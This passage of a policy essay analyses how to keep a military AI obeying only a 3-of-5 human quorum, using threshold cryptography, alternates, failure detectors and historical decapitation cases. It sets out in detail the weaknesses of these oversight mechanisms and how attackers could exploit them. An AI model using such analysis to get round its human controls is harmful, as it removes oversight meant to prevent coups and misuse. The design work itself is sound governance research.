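Only a full quorum should be able to restart functions that have stopped. If a technician or the most senior survivor could restart them, that person would have single-point authority. The new quorum should also review what the AI did in the meantime before reapproving each function.

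Engineers could enforce a rule against a single successor with permits that expire. Three members of the command group might approve high-consequence functions for 24 hours at a time, and the functions would stop unless three members renewed the permit. Nobody would need to prove that the other members were dead. But a jammed network or a missed meeting would also stop these functions.

### Splitting a key among five people

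Refilling the quorum has to keep it working without making it easier for a few members to misuse the system. Cryptography offers a way to do this. Suppose the AI accepts a high-consequence order only if it is digitally signed with a secret key. The designers then need to divide the key so that any three members, but no fewer, can use it.

Mechanical locks can enforce a 3-of-5 rule, but clumsily. A cabinet needs ten locks, one for each possible pair of members. Only the three members outside a pair have keys to its lock, so each member carries six keys. The numbers grow quickly. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) cites a problem in which any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet, which takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

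Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a quadratic curve. To share the number 7 among five members, a dealer picks a random curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, say

y = 7 + 3x + 2x².

Member 1 receives the value at x = 1, member 2 the value at x = 2, and so on. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 31. A real system would use far larger numbers.

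| Member | Original share | Share after renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 21 | 29 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 13 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 |

Any three members can work out the curve and find its value at zero. For members 1, 2 and 3, that value is three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third. With the original shares, this is 36 − 63 + 3 = −24, and adding 31 gives 7.

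Members 1 and 2 together can work out only that the secret is the third share plus 4. Since the third share could be any number from 0 to 30, so could the secret. Every answer is equally likely, so more computing power would not help them.

Shamir pointed out that a rule such as 3-of-5, where any three of five shares recover the key, protects against both loss and theft. If an accident destroys two shares and thieves copy two of the remaining three, the owners can still recover the key and the thieves cannot.

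In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing machine reads three executives' cards, assembles a temporary copy of the key and then destroys it. Someone who tampered with the machine could keep the copy, a serious weakness in a system meant to prevent a coup. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes a newer scheme in which each member uses their own share to compute part of the signature.

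### Renewing and moving the shares

A patient attacker might steal one share this year and two more over the next decade. To counter this, *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed renewing the shares periodically without changing the secret. In the simplest version, described in *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011), a dealer sends every member a new share and the members erase their old ones.

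Members can also renew their shares without a dealer. Each member makes up a random curve whose value at x = 0 is zero and sends every other member a point on it. Everyone adds the points they receive to their current share. This changes the shares but not the secret, because the curves add nothing at x = 0. In the table, the members' curves add up to 2x + x². The renewed shares of members 1, 2 and 3 still give the secret, 7, but a thief who combined the first two original shares with the third renewed one would get 22.

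After a renewal, an attacker has to start collecting shares again. But three old shares from the same period still produce the key, because the key has not changed. Three officials who left the quorum together and secretly kept copies of their shares could sign orders years later. Shamir noted that a departing executive's share is gone only once it is inaccessible "even to himself", and nobody can easily check that. If several members leave in suspicious circumstances, it is safer to replace the key.

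Renewal keeps the same members. To change them, the old members can transfer the key to a new committee by resharing, which *Pivot* (2026) describes for groups of servers. In the numerical example, members 1, 2 and 3 hold weighted values (3 × 12, −3 × 21 and 3) that add up to the secret. Each treats their value as a new secret and splits it among the incoming members, who add up the pieces they receive. Nobody ever sees the whole key. An old member who split a different number would silently change the key, so each must prove that they used the right one.

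Resharing needs a quorum of the old committee, so a 3-of-5 committee can reshare after one or two deaths but not after three. The threshold that prevents two plotters from signing an order also prevents two survivors from appointing a third member by cryptographic means. A committee that loses someone should therefore reshare quickly, before it loses anyone else. To survive the sudden loss of three members, it needs alternates who already hold cryptographic material.

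### Alternates who can act only after a vacancy

With Shamir's method, a dealer can easily give ten alternates shares of their own by adding points on the same curve without changing the existing ones. But this would turn the rule from 3-of-5 into 3-of-15, so three alternates could give orders while all five members were alive.

Giving each alternate a copy of one member's share is better, because two copies of the same point count only once and an order still needs three different seats. But the copy would also work while the member was alive. One way to prevent this, offered here as a design sketch, is to split the copy in two. Member 4's original share is 20, so the first alternate might hold 9 and a group of registrars 11. Neither number alone gives any information about the share. When the registrars certify that the seat is vacant, they release the 11, and the alternate adds it to the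 9. A second alternate would have a different pair of numbers that also adds up to 20.

The registrars could not give orders, because they would hold only half of each copy. They could still block a replacement by refusing to release their half, so they would need a quorum of their own, perhaps two of three, and would have to work far from the members. If they released a number too early, a member and an alternate could both approve orders for one seat, but the other two approvals would still have to come from other seats.

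The registrars also have to update their number each time the shares are renewed. In the table, member 4's share changes from 20 to 13, so the registrars would change their number from 11 to 4 and the alternate could keep the 9. Without that update, the alternate would inherit an obsolete share. Renewing the shares after a replacement also prevents a captured member from combining an old share with newer ones.

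### How much the alternates help

Suppose each person has an independent 50% chance of being lost. A 3-of-5 quorum without alternates then fails half the time. With two alternates per seat, a seat is empty only if all three people are lost, which has a probability of 0.5³ = 0.125. The quorum fails if three or more seats are empty:

10 × 0.125³ × 0.875² + 5 × 0.125⁴ × 0.875 + 0.125⁵ ≈ 0.016.

So ten extra people reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 1.6%. If each person has a 70% chance of being lost, the chance of failure falls from 84% to about 22%. That is a big improvement but still poor for a system meant to survive a war.

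Where the fifteen people are matters as much as how many there are. In this table each building has an independent 50% chance of destruction, and everyone inside is lost with it:

| Arrangement | Buildings | Chance that the quorum fails |
|---|---|---|
| Five members apart, no alternates | 5 | 50% |
| Each member in the same building as their own two alternates | 5 | 50% |
| All fifteen people in one building | 1 | 50% |
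| One person for each seat in each of three buildings | 3 | 12.5% |
| All fifteen people apart | 15 | 1.6% |

An official's deputy is a natural choice of alternate but often works in the same building, so an attack that destroys the building removes both. Placing a complete team at each of three sites works much better, because any one surviving site can fill all five seats.

Alternates who are far apart can still fail from a common cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that would stop all fifteen alternates at once, such as a failure of the network they all use or a flaw in their signing devices. The chance of failure is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.016, or about 11%. Adding more alternates could not reduce it below 10%. After the first few, it would be better to spend the money on a second communications network or a different make of device.

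### Bribery and coercion

More alternates mean more people whom an attacker can bribe or threaten, and alternates probably have fewer bodyguards than members do. Refilling also makes murder more useful to an attacker, because killing a member can then promote a corrupt alternate, whereas in an ordinary quorum it can only help to paralyse the group.

The next table compares five rules. The first column of results again assumes that each person has a 50% chance of being lost. The other two assume that each person has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, and the last also assumes that the attacker knows who is corrupt and can kill anyone ahead of them in line.

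| Rule | No valid order possible | Enough corrupt people to misuse the system | Same, if the attacker can also create vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, no alternates | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 seats, two alternates each | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 of 15 people | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Any 8 of 15 people | 50% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| One person with fourteen successors | 0.003% | 5% | 54% |

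The 2.3% risk is a worst case, because the attacker might have to kill as many as six people in the right order without making the registrars suspicious. It is still about twenty times the risk without alternates. The vacancy condition is worth its complexity because, if the alternates held working copies from the start, the risk would be the same 2.3% without the attacker having to kill anybody.

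A long line of succession (fifth row) is by far the most likely to leave someone in charge, but it is also by far the easiest for a patient assassin to exploit. Refilling is a reasonable compromise if the designers worry about both a coup and an attack. If they worry only about an attack, the line of succession is better.

### Who appoints the alternates

The calculations assume that people are corrupt independently of one another. That assumption fails if one leader chooses all the alternates, because they may all be loyal to that leader. The number of approvals required would never fall, but after three deaths the leader might control three of them. A leader who could also dismiss members could gain the same control without any deaths.

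Some published secret-sharing schemes can give one person control over a quorum. *Secret sharing scheme based on hashing* (2023) describes a dealer who keeps spare "controlling" shares, and can revoke a participant's share and substitute a spare to hold the threshold constant. This is convenient for managing access to a file, but in a government it would let the dealer remove critics while appearing to respect the quorum. Shamir described a company that gives its president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. Any three shares can sign a cheque, so the president can sign alone.

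A sensible rule would have several bodies, perhaps the legislature, the courts and the head of government, fill the five seats, with none choosing the members or alternates for more than two. Dismissing a member should require a second body's agreement. These rules would probably annoy any government working under them, and a party that controlled all the appointing bodies could still fill the quorum with loyalists.

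### Delay and the last resort

Refilling a seat also takes time. The registrars have to agree that it is vacant, find the alternate and release the number, and the alternate then has to learn enough about the situation to decide. Even the commanders in the 1977 exercise, who already held their posts, did not all reach a phone in time.

An attacker can lengthen the delay by flooding the network. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a way to renew shares even when messages arrive late. It tolerates some flooding attacks that defeat methods relying on timely delivery, but it does not guarantee an answer before a missile lands.

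Refilling the quorum therefore requires a stand-down until the replacements are in place. High-consequence functions would stop when the quorum failed and restart after the alternates had taken their seats and approved the restart. Until then, the AI would obey nobody's high-consequence orders. A slow or disputed replacement would prolong the pause without handing control to whoever was available.

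The hardest case is when three seats lose every holder. The remaining shares cannot produce the key, so the functions stay locked unless someone can install a new key. Anyone with that ability could also use it while the quorum was alive, which would make the rest of the design pointless. The designers could make the key irreplaceable and accept that the functions might be lost permanently. Or they could make replacement slow and public, for example by requiring separate votes of the legislature and a court, followed by a week's wait before the new key works.

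## How much is lost if no order can be given

Critics can fairly object that a stand-down invites an attack on the quorum's members, since killing three of five would disable forces that might otherwise take a war to destroy. The strength of this objection depends on how much retaliation the attacker would avoid and on which orders can wait until the quorum is working again.

### What an attacker gains

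Suppose an attacker expects retaliation to cause 100 units of damage if the victim's leaders are alive. If they are dead, the attacker has to multiply that figure by the chance that somebody regains the authority to respond, and then by the share of the forces that still works by that time. The figures below are invented:

| Victim's arrangement | Chance that authority returns | Forces still usable | Damage the attacker still expects | Damage avoided by killing the leaders |
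|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0% | 90% | 0 | 100 |
| Refilling within two days, exposed forces | 80% | 20% | 16 | 84 |
| Refilling within two days, hidden forces | 80% | 90% | 72 | 28 |
| Predelegation within an hour, exposed forces | 95% | 80% | 76 | 24 |

On these numbers, a slow quorum with hidden forces deters almost as well as quick predelegation with exposed forces. A country with missiles on submarines can therefore wait for its alternates without losing much deterrence. AI systems may be harder to hide if they depend on large data centres, which an enemy could bomb during the wait.

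An attacker who kills an army's leaders cannot be sure that the surviving officers will hold their fire. An AI system that refuses every order without three valid approvals is far more predictable, so an attacker who destroyed the quorum could count on the system not to respond. But the quorum would probably control only part of the country's forces. If a president and human crews still controlled the nuclear weapons, the country could still use them to retaliate.

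An attacker may kill leaders to avoid retaliation, but also to change the government or just to cause a few days of confusion. A good fallback does less to discourage attacks with the last two aims.

### Iran loses its leaders twice

Iran lost much of its leadership in June 2025 and again in February 2026. In the first war, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, survived in an underground hideout. He named three senior clerics as possible successors, according to a New York Times report cited in Iran International's *Khamenei picks possible successors amid war, son Mojtaba not among them* (2025). Iran International reported that Israel's opening strike killed at least twenty commanders, including Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of the general staff, and Hossein Salami, the head of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls Iran's ballistic missiles. Khamenei replaced both men the same day.

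Ynet's *Amid threat of US war and protests, Khamenei hands Iran's reins to top adviser*, again relaying The New York Times, reported that Khamenei had set up four layers of succession for the posts he personally appointed people to. He had also delegated authority to a small circle of aides in case he died or lost contact.

Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line* reported that the Guards had gone further, passing authority far down the ranks before the second attack, and that each figure in the command structure had named successors three ranks down. Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guards at an American policy organization, traced the doctrine to the collapse of Iraq's forces during the 2003 invasion. Each of Iran's 31 provinces has its own Guards headquarters and chain of command so that units cut off from Tehran can keep fighting, according to RFE/RL's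 *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*.

American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the war, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). The dead also included the defence minister and Mohammad Pakpour, whom Khamenei had chosen eight months earlier to replace Salami. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* (2026) relayed one estimate that at least 40 leaders were killed, and cited American officials as saying that the attackers took advantage of a meeting between Khamenei and several senior officials. A quorum that gathers in one room to vote would give an attacker the same opportunity.

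Iran began to respond in less than three hours, launching missiles and drones at Israel, the Gulf states and Iraq's Kurdistan Region, according to Rudaw's *Iran vows to continue attacks on Israel, US bases* (2026). Bloomberg's *US, Israel Launch Attacks on Iran as Trump Urges Uprising* described the response as bigger and faster than the one in June 2025, but the Institute for the Study of War thought it significantly smaller, with 20 missile barrages against Israel that reportedly contained only two to four missiles each. The assessments may differ partly because Bloomberg was describing attacks across the region while the institute was comparing missiles fired at Israel. The institute attributed the small barrages to strikes on launchers and missile bases. If that is right, a shortage of working launchers limited Iran's response more than a lack of orders did.

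### Strikes that the government disowned

The speed came with less control over targets. On 1 March Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, and one struck housing for foreign workers and injured a person, according to The Jerusalem Post. Oman was an odd target for Iran because its foreign minister had recently been meeting American envoys ahead of indirect talks between Washington and Tehran. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the attack "was not our choice", as quoted in Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026). He said some units had become isolated and were following general instructions they had received in advance.

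Under the constitution, Khamenei's powers had passed to a council of three: the president, the head of the judiciary and a member of the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and lawyers. On 7 March the president, Masoud Pezeshkian, apologized to Iran's neighbours and said the attacks on them should stop. The Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) reported that missiles and drones flew toward Gulf states the same day. The Guards had answered only to Khamenei and now seemed to be choosing their own targets. Airstrikes had also hit buildings associated with the 88 clerics who choose a supreme leader, which probably delayed their meeting.

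Pezeshkian said that the armed forces, "left without commanders, acted on their own authority", according to The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*. He soon retreated from his apology, and both he and Araghchi had diplomatic reasons to blame units they could not reach. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* dismisses the story of lost control as political rhetoric. It argues that attacks on several Gulf states within hours point to a planned campaign, which Tehran had repeatedly threatened before the war. Araghchi himself said that the government had already told the forces to be careful about their targets, so someone could evidently still send them messages.

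Both accounts could be largely true. The advance instructions may have called for attacks across the Gulf, and the new leaders may then have lacked the authority to change them. Eisenhower's instructions to American commanders lapsed once a commander could reach the president. It is unclear whether Iran's instructions had a similar limit, or whether the Guards would have respected one.

### Did the fallback discourage the attack?

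The New York Times had reported Khamenei's succession plans on 22 February, six days before the war, and the Guards' decentralization was publicly known. Neither prevented the United States and Israel from killing him. They wanted to topple the government as well as limit its response, so they had reasons to strike even if a successor took over quickly.

They also targeted the successors. Collinson's *How Israel killing leaders in Iran could complicate Trump's search for an endgame* reports that Israel killed Ali Larijani, then the country's de facto leader, and the intelligence minister a day later. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader, and the government was still in power when the two sides agreed in June to halt the war. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) judges that the commanders Mojtaba appointed in August were at least as aggressive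 as the dead ones.

Iran's experience is poor support for the idea that a fallback keeps leaders safe, but it does support the narrower claim that a fallback preserves the ability to respond. These conclusions need some caution, because successful deterrence leaves no war to study. Other enemies may have considered killing a country's leaders and dropped the idea because they expected retaliation even if the leaders died.

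### What happens to armed groups

Researchers have studied the killing of leaders much more thoroughly in insurgent and terrorist groups, and two of the best-known studies disagree. *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death* (Jordan 2011) summarizes Jordan's earlier study of 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which governments targeted a group's leaders. She found that 53% of the groups that lost leaders fell apart, while 70% of the groups that never lost leaders were no longer active. She concluded that killing or arresting leaders is generally ineffective and sometimes counterproductive.

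In *Does Decapitation Work?*, Johnston (2012) objected that governments tend to remove leaders at turning points, when one side may already be winning. He therefore compared successful attempts with failed ones, since luck often determines which succeed. For example, Russian agents once hid explosives in a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his itinerary changed and he travelled with another driver.

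| | Jordan | Johnston |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, 1975–2003 |
| Comparison | Groups that never lost a leader | Attempts that failed |
| Outcome | Whether the group fell apart | Whether the campaign ended, or the government won, that year |
| Result after losing a leader | 53% fell apart, against 70% | 27 points more likely to end, 32 points more likely to end in a government victory |

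Johnston studied 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders, 46 of which succeeded. The increases in the chances of a campaign ending and of the government winning are large compared with the chances in an ordinary year, which were about 9% and 5%. He found little sign that failed attempts had produced the difference by provoking insurgents.

Johnston's comparison is the better guide to cause and effect. Jordan's would make groups that lost leaders look hardier than they were, because a group that lasts thirty years has had far more chances to lose a leader than one that collapses in its first year. But the studies also measure different outcomes. Killing a leader could help a government win this year and still leave most old, large groups standing in the long run. Jordan found that groups older than 40 years always survived the loss of a leader, and that such attacks rarely worked against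 groups with more than 500 members.

Hamas and Hezbollah fit her pattern better than Johnston's average. Israel killed two top Hamas leaders in 2004, and Hamas won the Palestinian elections two years later. Israel has also killed leaders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran supports, but the Associated Press reported its fighters clashing with Israeli troops in March 2026. The group had not joined the retaliation on the first day of the Iran war, though that may have been by choice.

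### Why states differ

The Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups* points out that secrecy makes succession harder for terrorist groups. They cannot easily publish a line of succession or hold an election in hiding. A state can do both, and its tax offices and army barracks keep working in the meantime. The Guards alone have around 150,000 troops, 300 times the size at which Jordan found that groups become hard to break. Johnston included only guerrilla wars in which the government had the superior weapons, so his study doesn't cover the risks of attacking a state that can fire missiles back.

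The record of decapitation against states is also poor. Johnston quotes the political scientist Robert Pape's view that killing leaders "has never been effective" as a way to coerce another state in war. CSIS's *Why Decapitation Will Not Solve the United States' Iran Problem* argues that leaders preside over networks of people with money, guns and everything to lose, who usually fight to keep power. It names some successes, including Panama after the United States removed Manuel Noriega in 1989. Most of these involved replacing a government, but a defender worried about decapitation wants to know whether its forces could still respond the next morning, which neither Jordan nor Johnston measured.

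The resilience of states should give little comfort to anyone designing an AI quorum. Reuters attributed Iran's survival to layered institutions that did not depend on a few individuals. An AI force that obeys only when three of five keyholders agree does depend on a few individuals, and it has no colonels who might carry on without them. If AI systems replace those colonels, the state loses some of the resilience that these studies describe.

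### How long each order can wait

Whether that loss matters depends on the order. The next table gives rough judgments of how much harm a delay would do for seven kinds of AI command, assuming that nobody has approved any rules in advance. The last column gives an equally rough judgment of how useful each command would be to someone trying to seize power.

| Command | An hour's delay | A day's delay | A week's delay | Use in a coup |
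|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Missiles land | Further waves land | Defended cities and bases may be in ruins | Low |
| Cyber defence | Intruders spread | Power or payments may fail | Repairs may take months | Usually low |
| Retaliation | Small if forces are hidden | Small if forces are hidden | The enemy may doubt it will come | Low |
| Offensive strikes | A moving target escapes | Troops in battle lack support | A campaign may fail | Moderate |
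| Armed deployment at home | Usually small | Police may be overstretched | Disorder may spread | Very high |
| Mass surveillance | Usually small | A suspect may get away | Investigations stall | High |
| Changing the AI's instructions or its commanders | Usually small | Usually small | Instructions become outdated | Very high |

Cyber defence, like missile defence, cannot wait even an hour, so it also needs rules that the quorum approved in advance. Retaliation is meant to make an enemy expect punishment, so it may be able to wait two days if the enemy believes it will come. Exposed forces cannot safely wait that long, as Iran's launchers showed.

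The three commands most useful for a coup are armed deployment at home, surveillance of the population and changes to the AI itself. All three can normally wait a day. Delay also hurts plotters more than it hurts a lawful government, because plotters need to hold the ministries and broadcasters before opponents can organize, while a government that wants more patrols next week loses little by waiting a day. People can do some of the work in the meantime. Ordinary police, for example, can guard a parliament without AI. They will be less able to do so if governments let their human forces decline.

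So the hypothesis that coup commands can wait is mostly right, but it has some uncomfortable exceptions:

- On the first day of the 2026 war, Iran's government imposed a near-total internet blackout. The Institute for the Study of War thought that it probably wanted to stop people from organizing demonstrations. A government could describe the same order as urgent cyber defence.
- If armed men storm the legislature, an hour's delay could be fatal. Plotters would also claim that armed men were storming the legislature.
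- An air-defence system that can shoot down a bomber can also shoot down the aircraft carrying a lawful successor.
- If an enemy steals a member's key, somebody has to cancel it at once, although this changes who may command the AI.

Narrower commands would remove some of the danger. Advance rules for cyber defence could let the AI disconnect an infected power station but not the public's phones. Air-defence rules could exclude aircraft that took off from the country's own airfields, though this would also exclude a hijacked one. For armed deployment at home, it seems wiser to accept the delay and keep enough human police to handle the first hours of an attack.

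Cancelling a key should require fewer approvals than issuing one. One official might suspend a stolen key immediately, while a new key would require three approvals. The suspended seat would count as lost and the threshold would stay at three, so the official could not gain control by suspending rivals. But suspending three of them would paralyse the quorum, so each official should be able to suspend only one key until the others have reviewed the suspension.

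## Whether a fallback can tell a dead quorum from a silent one

The registrars who release a key to an alternate, the general who retaliates on his own authority and the duty officers in Perimeter's bunker must all decide that somebody else is gone. Often their main evidence is that nobody answers. Replacing a silent official is risky because the official may still be alive and giving orders that the replacement cannot hear.

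Perimeter's designers wanted the system to require signs of nuclear explosions as well as silence from commanders. A fallback for an AI quorum may have no comparable evidence to check, since an enemy could kill three officials with poison or a car bomb.

### Dead or just slow

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in groups of machines that must agree on something, such as whether to record a transaction. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee a decision if even one machine might stop without warning. The proof assumes that:

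- messages can take any length of time to arrive, and machines can run at any speed;
- the machines have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot give up on a silent colleague after a set time;
- nothing tells a machine that another has stopped;
- every message eventually arrives, exactly once, and no machine lies.

The result holds even if every message is delivered, because without a deadline for delivery, a machine that has stopped looks exactly like one that is running very slowly.

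The proof shows that some starting position leaves both outcomes open, and that the group can always receive its oldest waiting message, perhaps after a few others, with both still open. Repeating this step forever delivers every message without anyone deciding. Fischer and colleagues did not conclude that real systems must fail. A designer can assume a limit on delays, or settle for a procedure that reaches a decision with probability 1. Five officials with watches can agree to treat an hour's silence as death, but they are guessing how long a living colleague could be out of contact.

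*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) shows that machines can reach agreement even when they guess badly which of them have crashed. In its model, each machine keeps a list of the others it suspects of having crashed, which it can revise repeatedly. If most machines are working, they can still agree as long as two conditions hold for long enough. Every crashed machine must be on some working machine's list, and at least one working machine must be on no machine's list. In practice, machines send regular "alive" messages, and a machine that wrongly suspects another takes it off the list and waits longer next time.

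If the suspicions are always wrong, the group may never decide, but it will not make two conflicting decisions. Bad detection can harm liveness but not safety, because a suspicion only prompts the machines to try again under another leader, and any decision still needs a majority. Predelegation and dead-hand systems lack that protection because the suspicion itself confers authority, so a mistake can produce an order that nobody should have given.

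Chandra and Toueg also mention Isis, a system that shut down any machine it had wrongly identified as crashed, so that every machine it listed as down really was down. A command system could likewise rule that an official whom the registrars have declared dead loses the seat even if later found alive. That is harsh, but it prevents two people from holding one seat.

### How long to wait

Suppose each member's office sends a signal every minute, and the network loses 10% of signals, each independently of the rest. A monitoring post declares the member lost after a set number of consecutive signals fail to arrive. If that number is three, the chance of losing three particular signals is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A new run of losses can begin only after a signal that arrived, so false alarms for each member occur on average once every 1/(0.9 × 0.1³) ≈ 1,111 minutes.

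| Missed signals before the trigger fires | Average time between false alarms | Usual delay after a real death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 minutes | Up to 1 minute |
| 3 | 18.5 hours | 2 to 3 minutes |
| 6 | 2.1 years | 5 to 6 minutes |
| 10 | 21,000 years | 9 to 10 minutes |

Waiting three minutes longer cuts false alarms from roughly one a day to one every two years, but real decapitations are also rare. If one happened every 50 years, the six-signal trigger would produce about 24 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm would have only a 4% chance of being genuine.

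In theory, monitoring a whole quorum is easier than monitoring one president, because a 3-of-5 quorum fails only when three members are gone. If the trigger fires when any three of the five have each missed three signals in a row, false alarms fall to about one every 190 years, and the trigger still responds within about three minutes.

Engineers can also work backwards from the performance they need. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) gives the example of a monitor that must notice a crash within 30 seconds and, on average, make at most one mistake a month and correct it within a minute. With 1% of messages lost and an average delay of 0.02 seconds, a signal every 9.97 seconds is enough. Their method checks each signal against the time it was due. A common alternative restarts a timer whenever a signal arrives, so one unusually quick signal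 makes the next more likely to seem late.

The frequency of a monitor's mistakes needs to be measured separately from their duration, because two monitors can be wrong for the same share of the time while one is wrong four times as often. This distinction helps in choosing a trigger. A false stand-down does harm for as long as it lasts, so correcting it quickly helps a good deal. A dead hand may launch the missiles on its first mistake, before any correction, so only the frequency matters.

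### One fault can silence every line

All these figures hold only if signals are lost independently. Chen and colleagues note that even ordinary signals behave independently only if the gap between them is long enough. If all five members' signals pass through one relay that breaks down for an hour once every ten years, the trigger that should have fired falsely once every 190 years will do so about once a decade. Raising the limit from three missed signals to ten, or even fifty, will not prevent this.

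Jamming is worse, because the enemy chooses when the losses happen and how long they last. The enemy can also exploit methods that adjust to network conditions. If the monitor waits longer after each mistake, an enemy could cause brief outages for weeks until the wait had grown to hours, and then attack.

On 24 November 1961 (the date given in The Week's *7 close calls in the nuclear age*), a signal board at Strategic Air Command headquarters in Omaha indicated trouble at the radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles over the Arctic. Officers tried to call Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead as well. Duplicate and triplicate circuits were supposed to make this impossible, but *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) reported that the backup lines all ran together at one point, where the fault occurred.

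General Thomas Power, who led the command, ordered the bombers on alert to move to their runways and prepare to take off. Contact returned after just over four minutes. The bombers continued to the runways as a precaution, and half of the command's fleet was in position 12½ minutes after the order. Power then sent them back to routine alert.

Several things kept the silence from leading to war. Intelligence had found no Soviet preparations for an attack, and Power chose a reversible step. If he had sent the bombers up, they would have turned back without a further order, which left at least two hours to investigate and for the president to decide. Fryklund got this reassuring account from officials who were keen to deny that an accidental war had been possible and who would not reveal the exact cause.

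Later accounts differ on the details. Disaster-Wise's *Defcon Diaries* (2014), a blog, attributes the outage to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay near Colorado Springs and says short-wave radio helped rule out an attack. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes it to a telephone company's switch in Colorado and credits direct contact between a bomber and a radar station. The newspaper story mentions neither check. All three accounts agree on the point most relevant to a trigger, which is that a single fault cut several links at once.

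In October 2010, a control centre at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 Minuteman III missiles, about a ninth of the country's land-based long-range missiles, for nearly 45 minutes. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that one launch control centre had apparently transmitted in the wrong time slot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command told reporters that normal monitoring resumed once crews isolated that centre and shut it down. Similar faults had occurred at two other bases in the late 1990s.

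Security teams with cameras checked all 50 launch sites, and an airborne control centre could have taken over if the president had ordered a launch. The Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon* reports that the Air Force maintained it never lost the ability to fire the missiles. It was also peacetime, and nobody had a particular reason to read the silence as an attack.

In the worked example, the three-signal trigger would have fired in both 1961 and 2010, and the six-signal trigger only in 2010. Physical inspection is an excellent check because it does not use the broken network, but inspecting the missile sites took several hours. A trigger that waits for an inspection therefore suits a stand-down far better than a decision about missiles in flight.

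### The silence aboard B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 dropped small practice depth charges to tell it to surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal, but the Soviet submarine commanders later said they never received the notice, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

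Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on the Soviet submarine B-59, described heat of 45 to 50 degrees and officers fainting from bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov says Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there". Savitsky then calmed down, consulted officers Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

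In the popular version, the captain could fire only if all three senior officers agreed, and Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) tells it this way but warns that the details are controversial. If true, it would be a 3-of-3 quorum preventing a nuclear attack. The witnesses' accounts differ considerably:

| Witness | Account | Position |
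|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied under water, then consulted two officers and surfaced | On board, but not on the conning tower |
| Ryurik Ketov | Savitsky gave the order after surfacing, when American planes and searchlights startled him | Captain of another submarine |
| Arkhipov | Savitsky was blinded and shocked, and could have dived and used his weapons; no mention of a nuclear order | On the conning tower with Savitsky |

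Ketov said that Savitsky tried to go below, but that a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Arkhipov's account, which the National Security Archive published in English in 2022, leaves out his part. He gave it in 1997 to defend the navy's reputation, so his silence about a nuclear order is weak evidence that there wasn't one. However, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

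The three-officer rule has the least support. Orlov describes officers consulting about surfacing, not voting on whether to fire. The captains reportedly had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. On a sister submarine, B-130, a weapons security officer told the captain that nobody could arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the captains may not have shared a clear understanding of the rules.

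A colleague who had better information and the standing to interrupt probably prevented harm. Savitsky had wrongly inferred from a dead radio and nearby explosions that war had begun. The American instructions of 1959 allowed the Atlantic commander to make a similar inference, but only after he had tried every available channel. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once.

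### Two authorities at once

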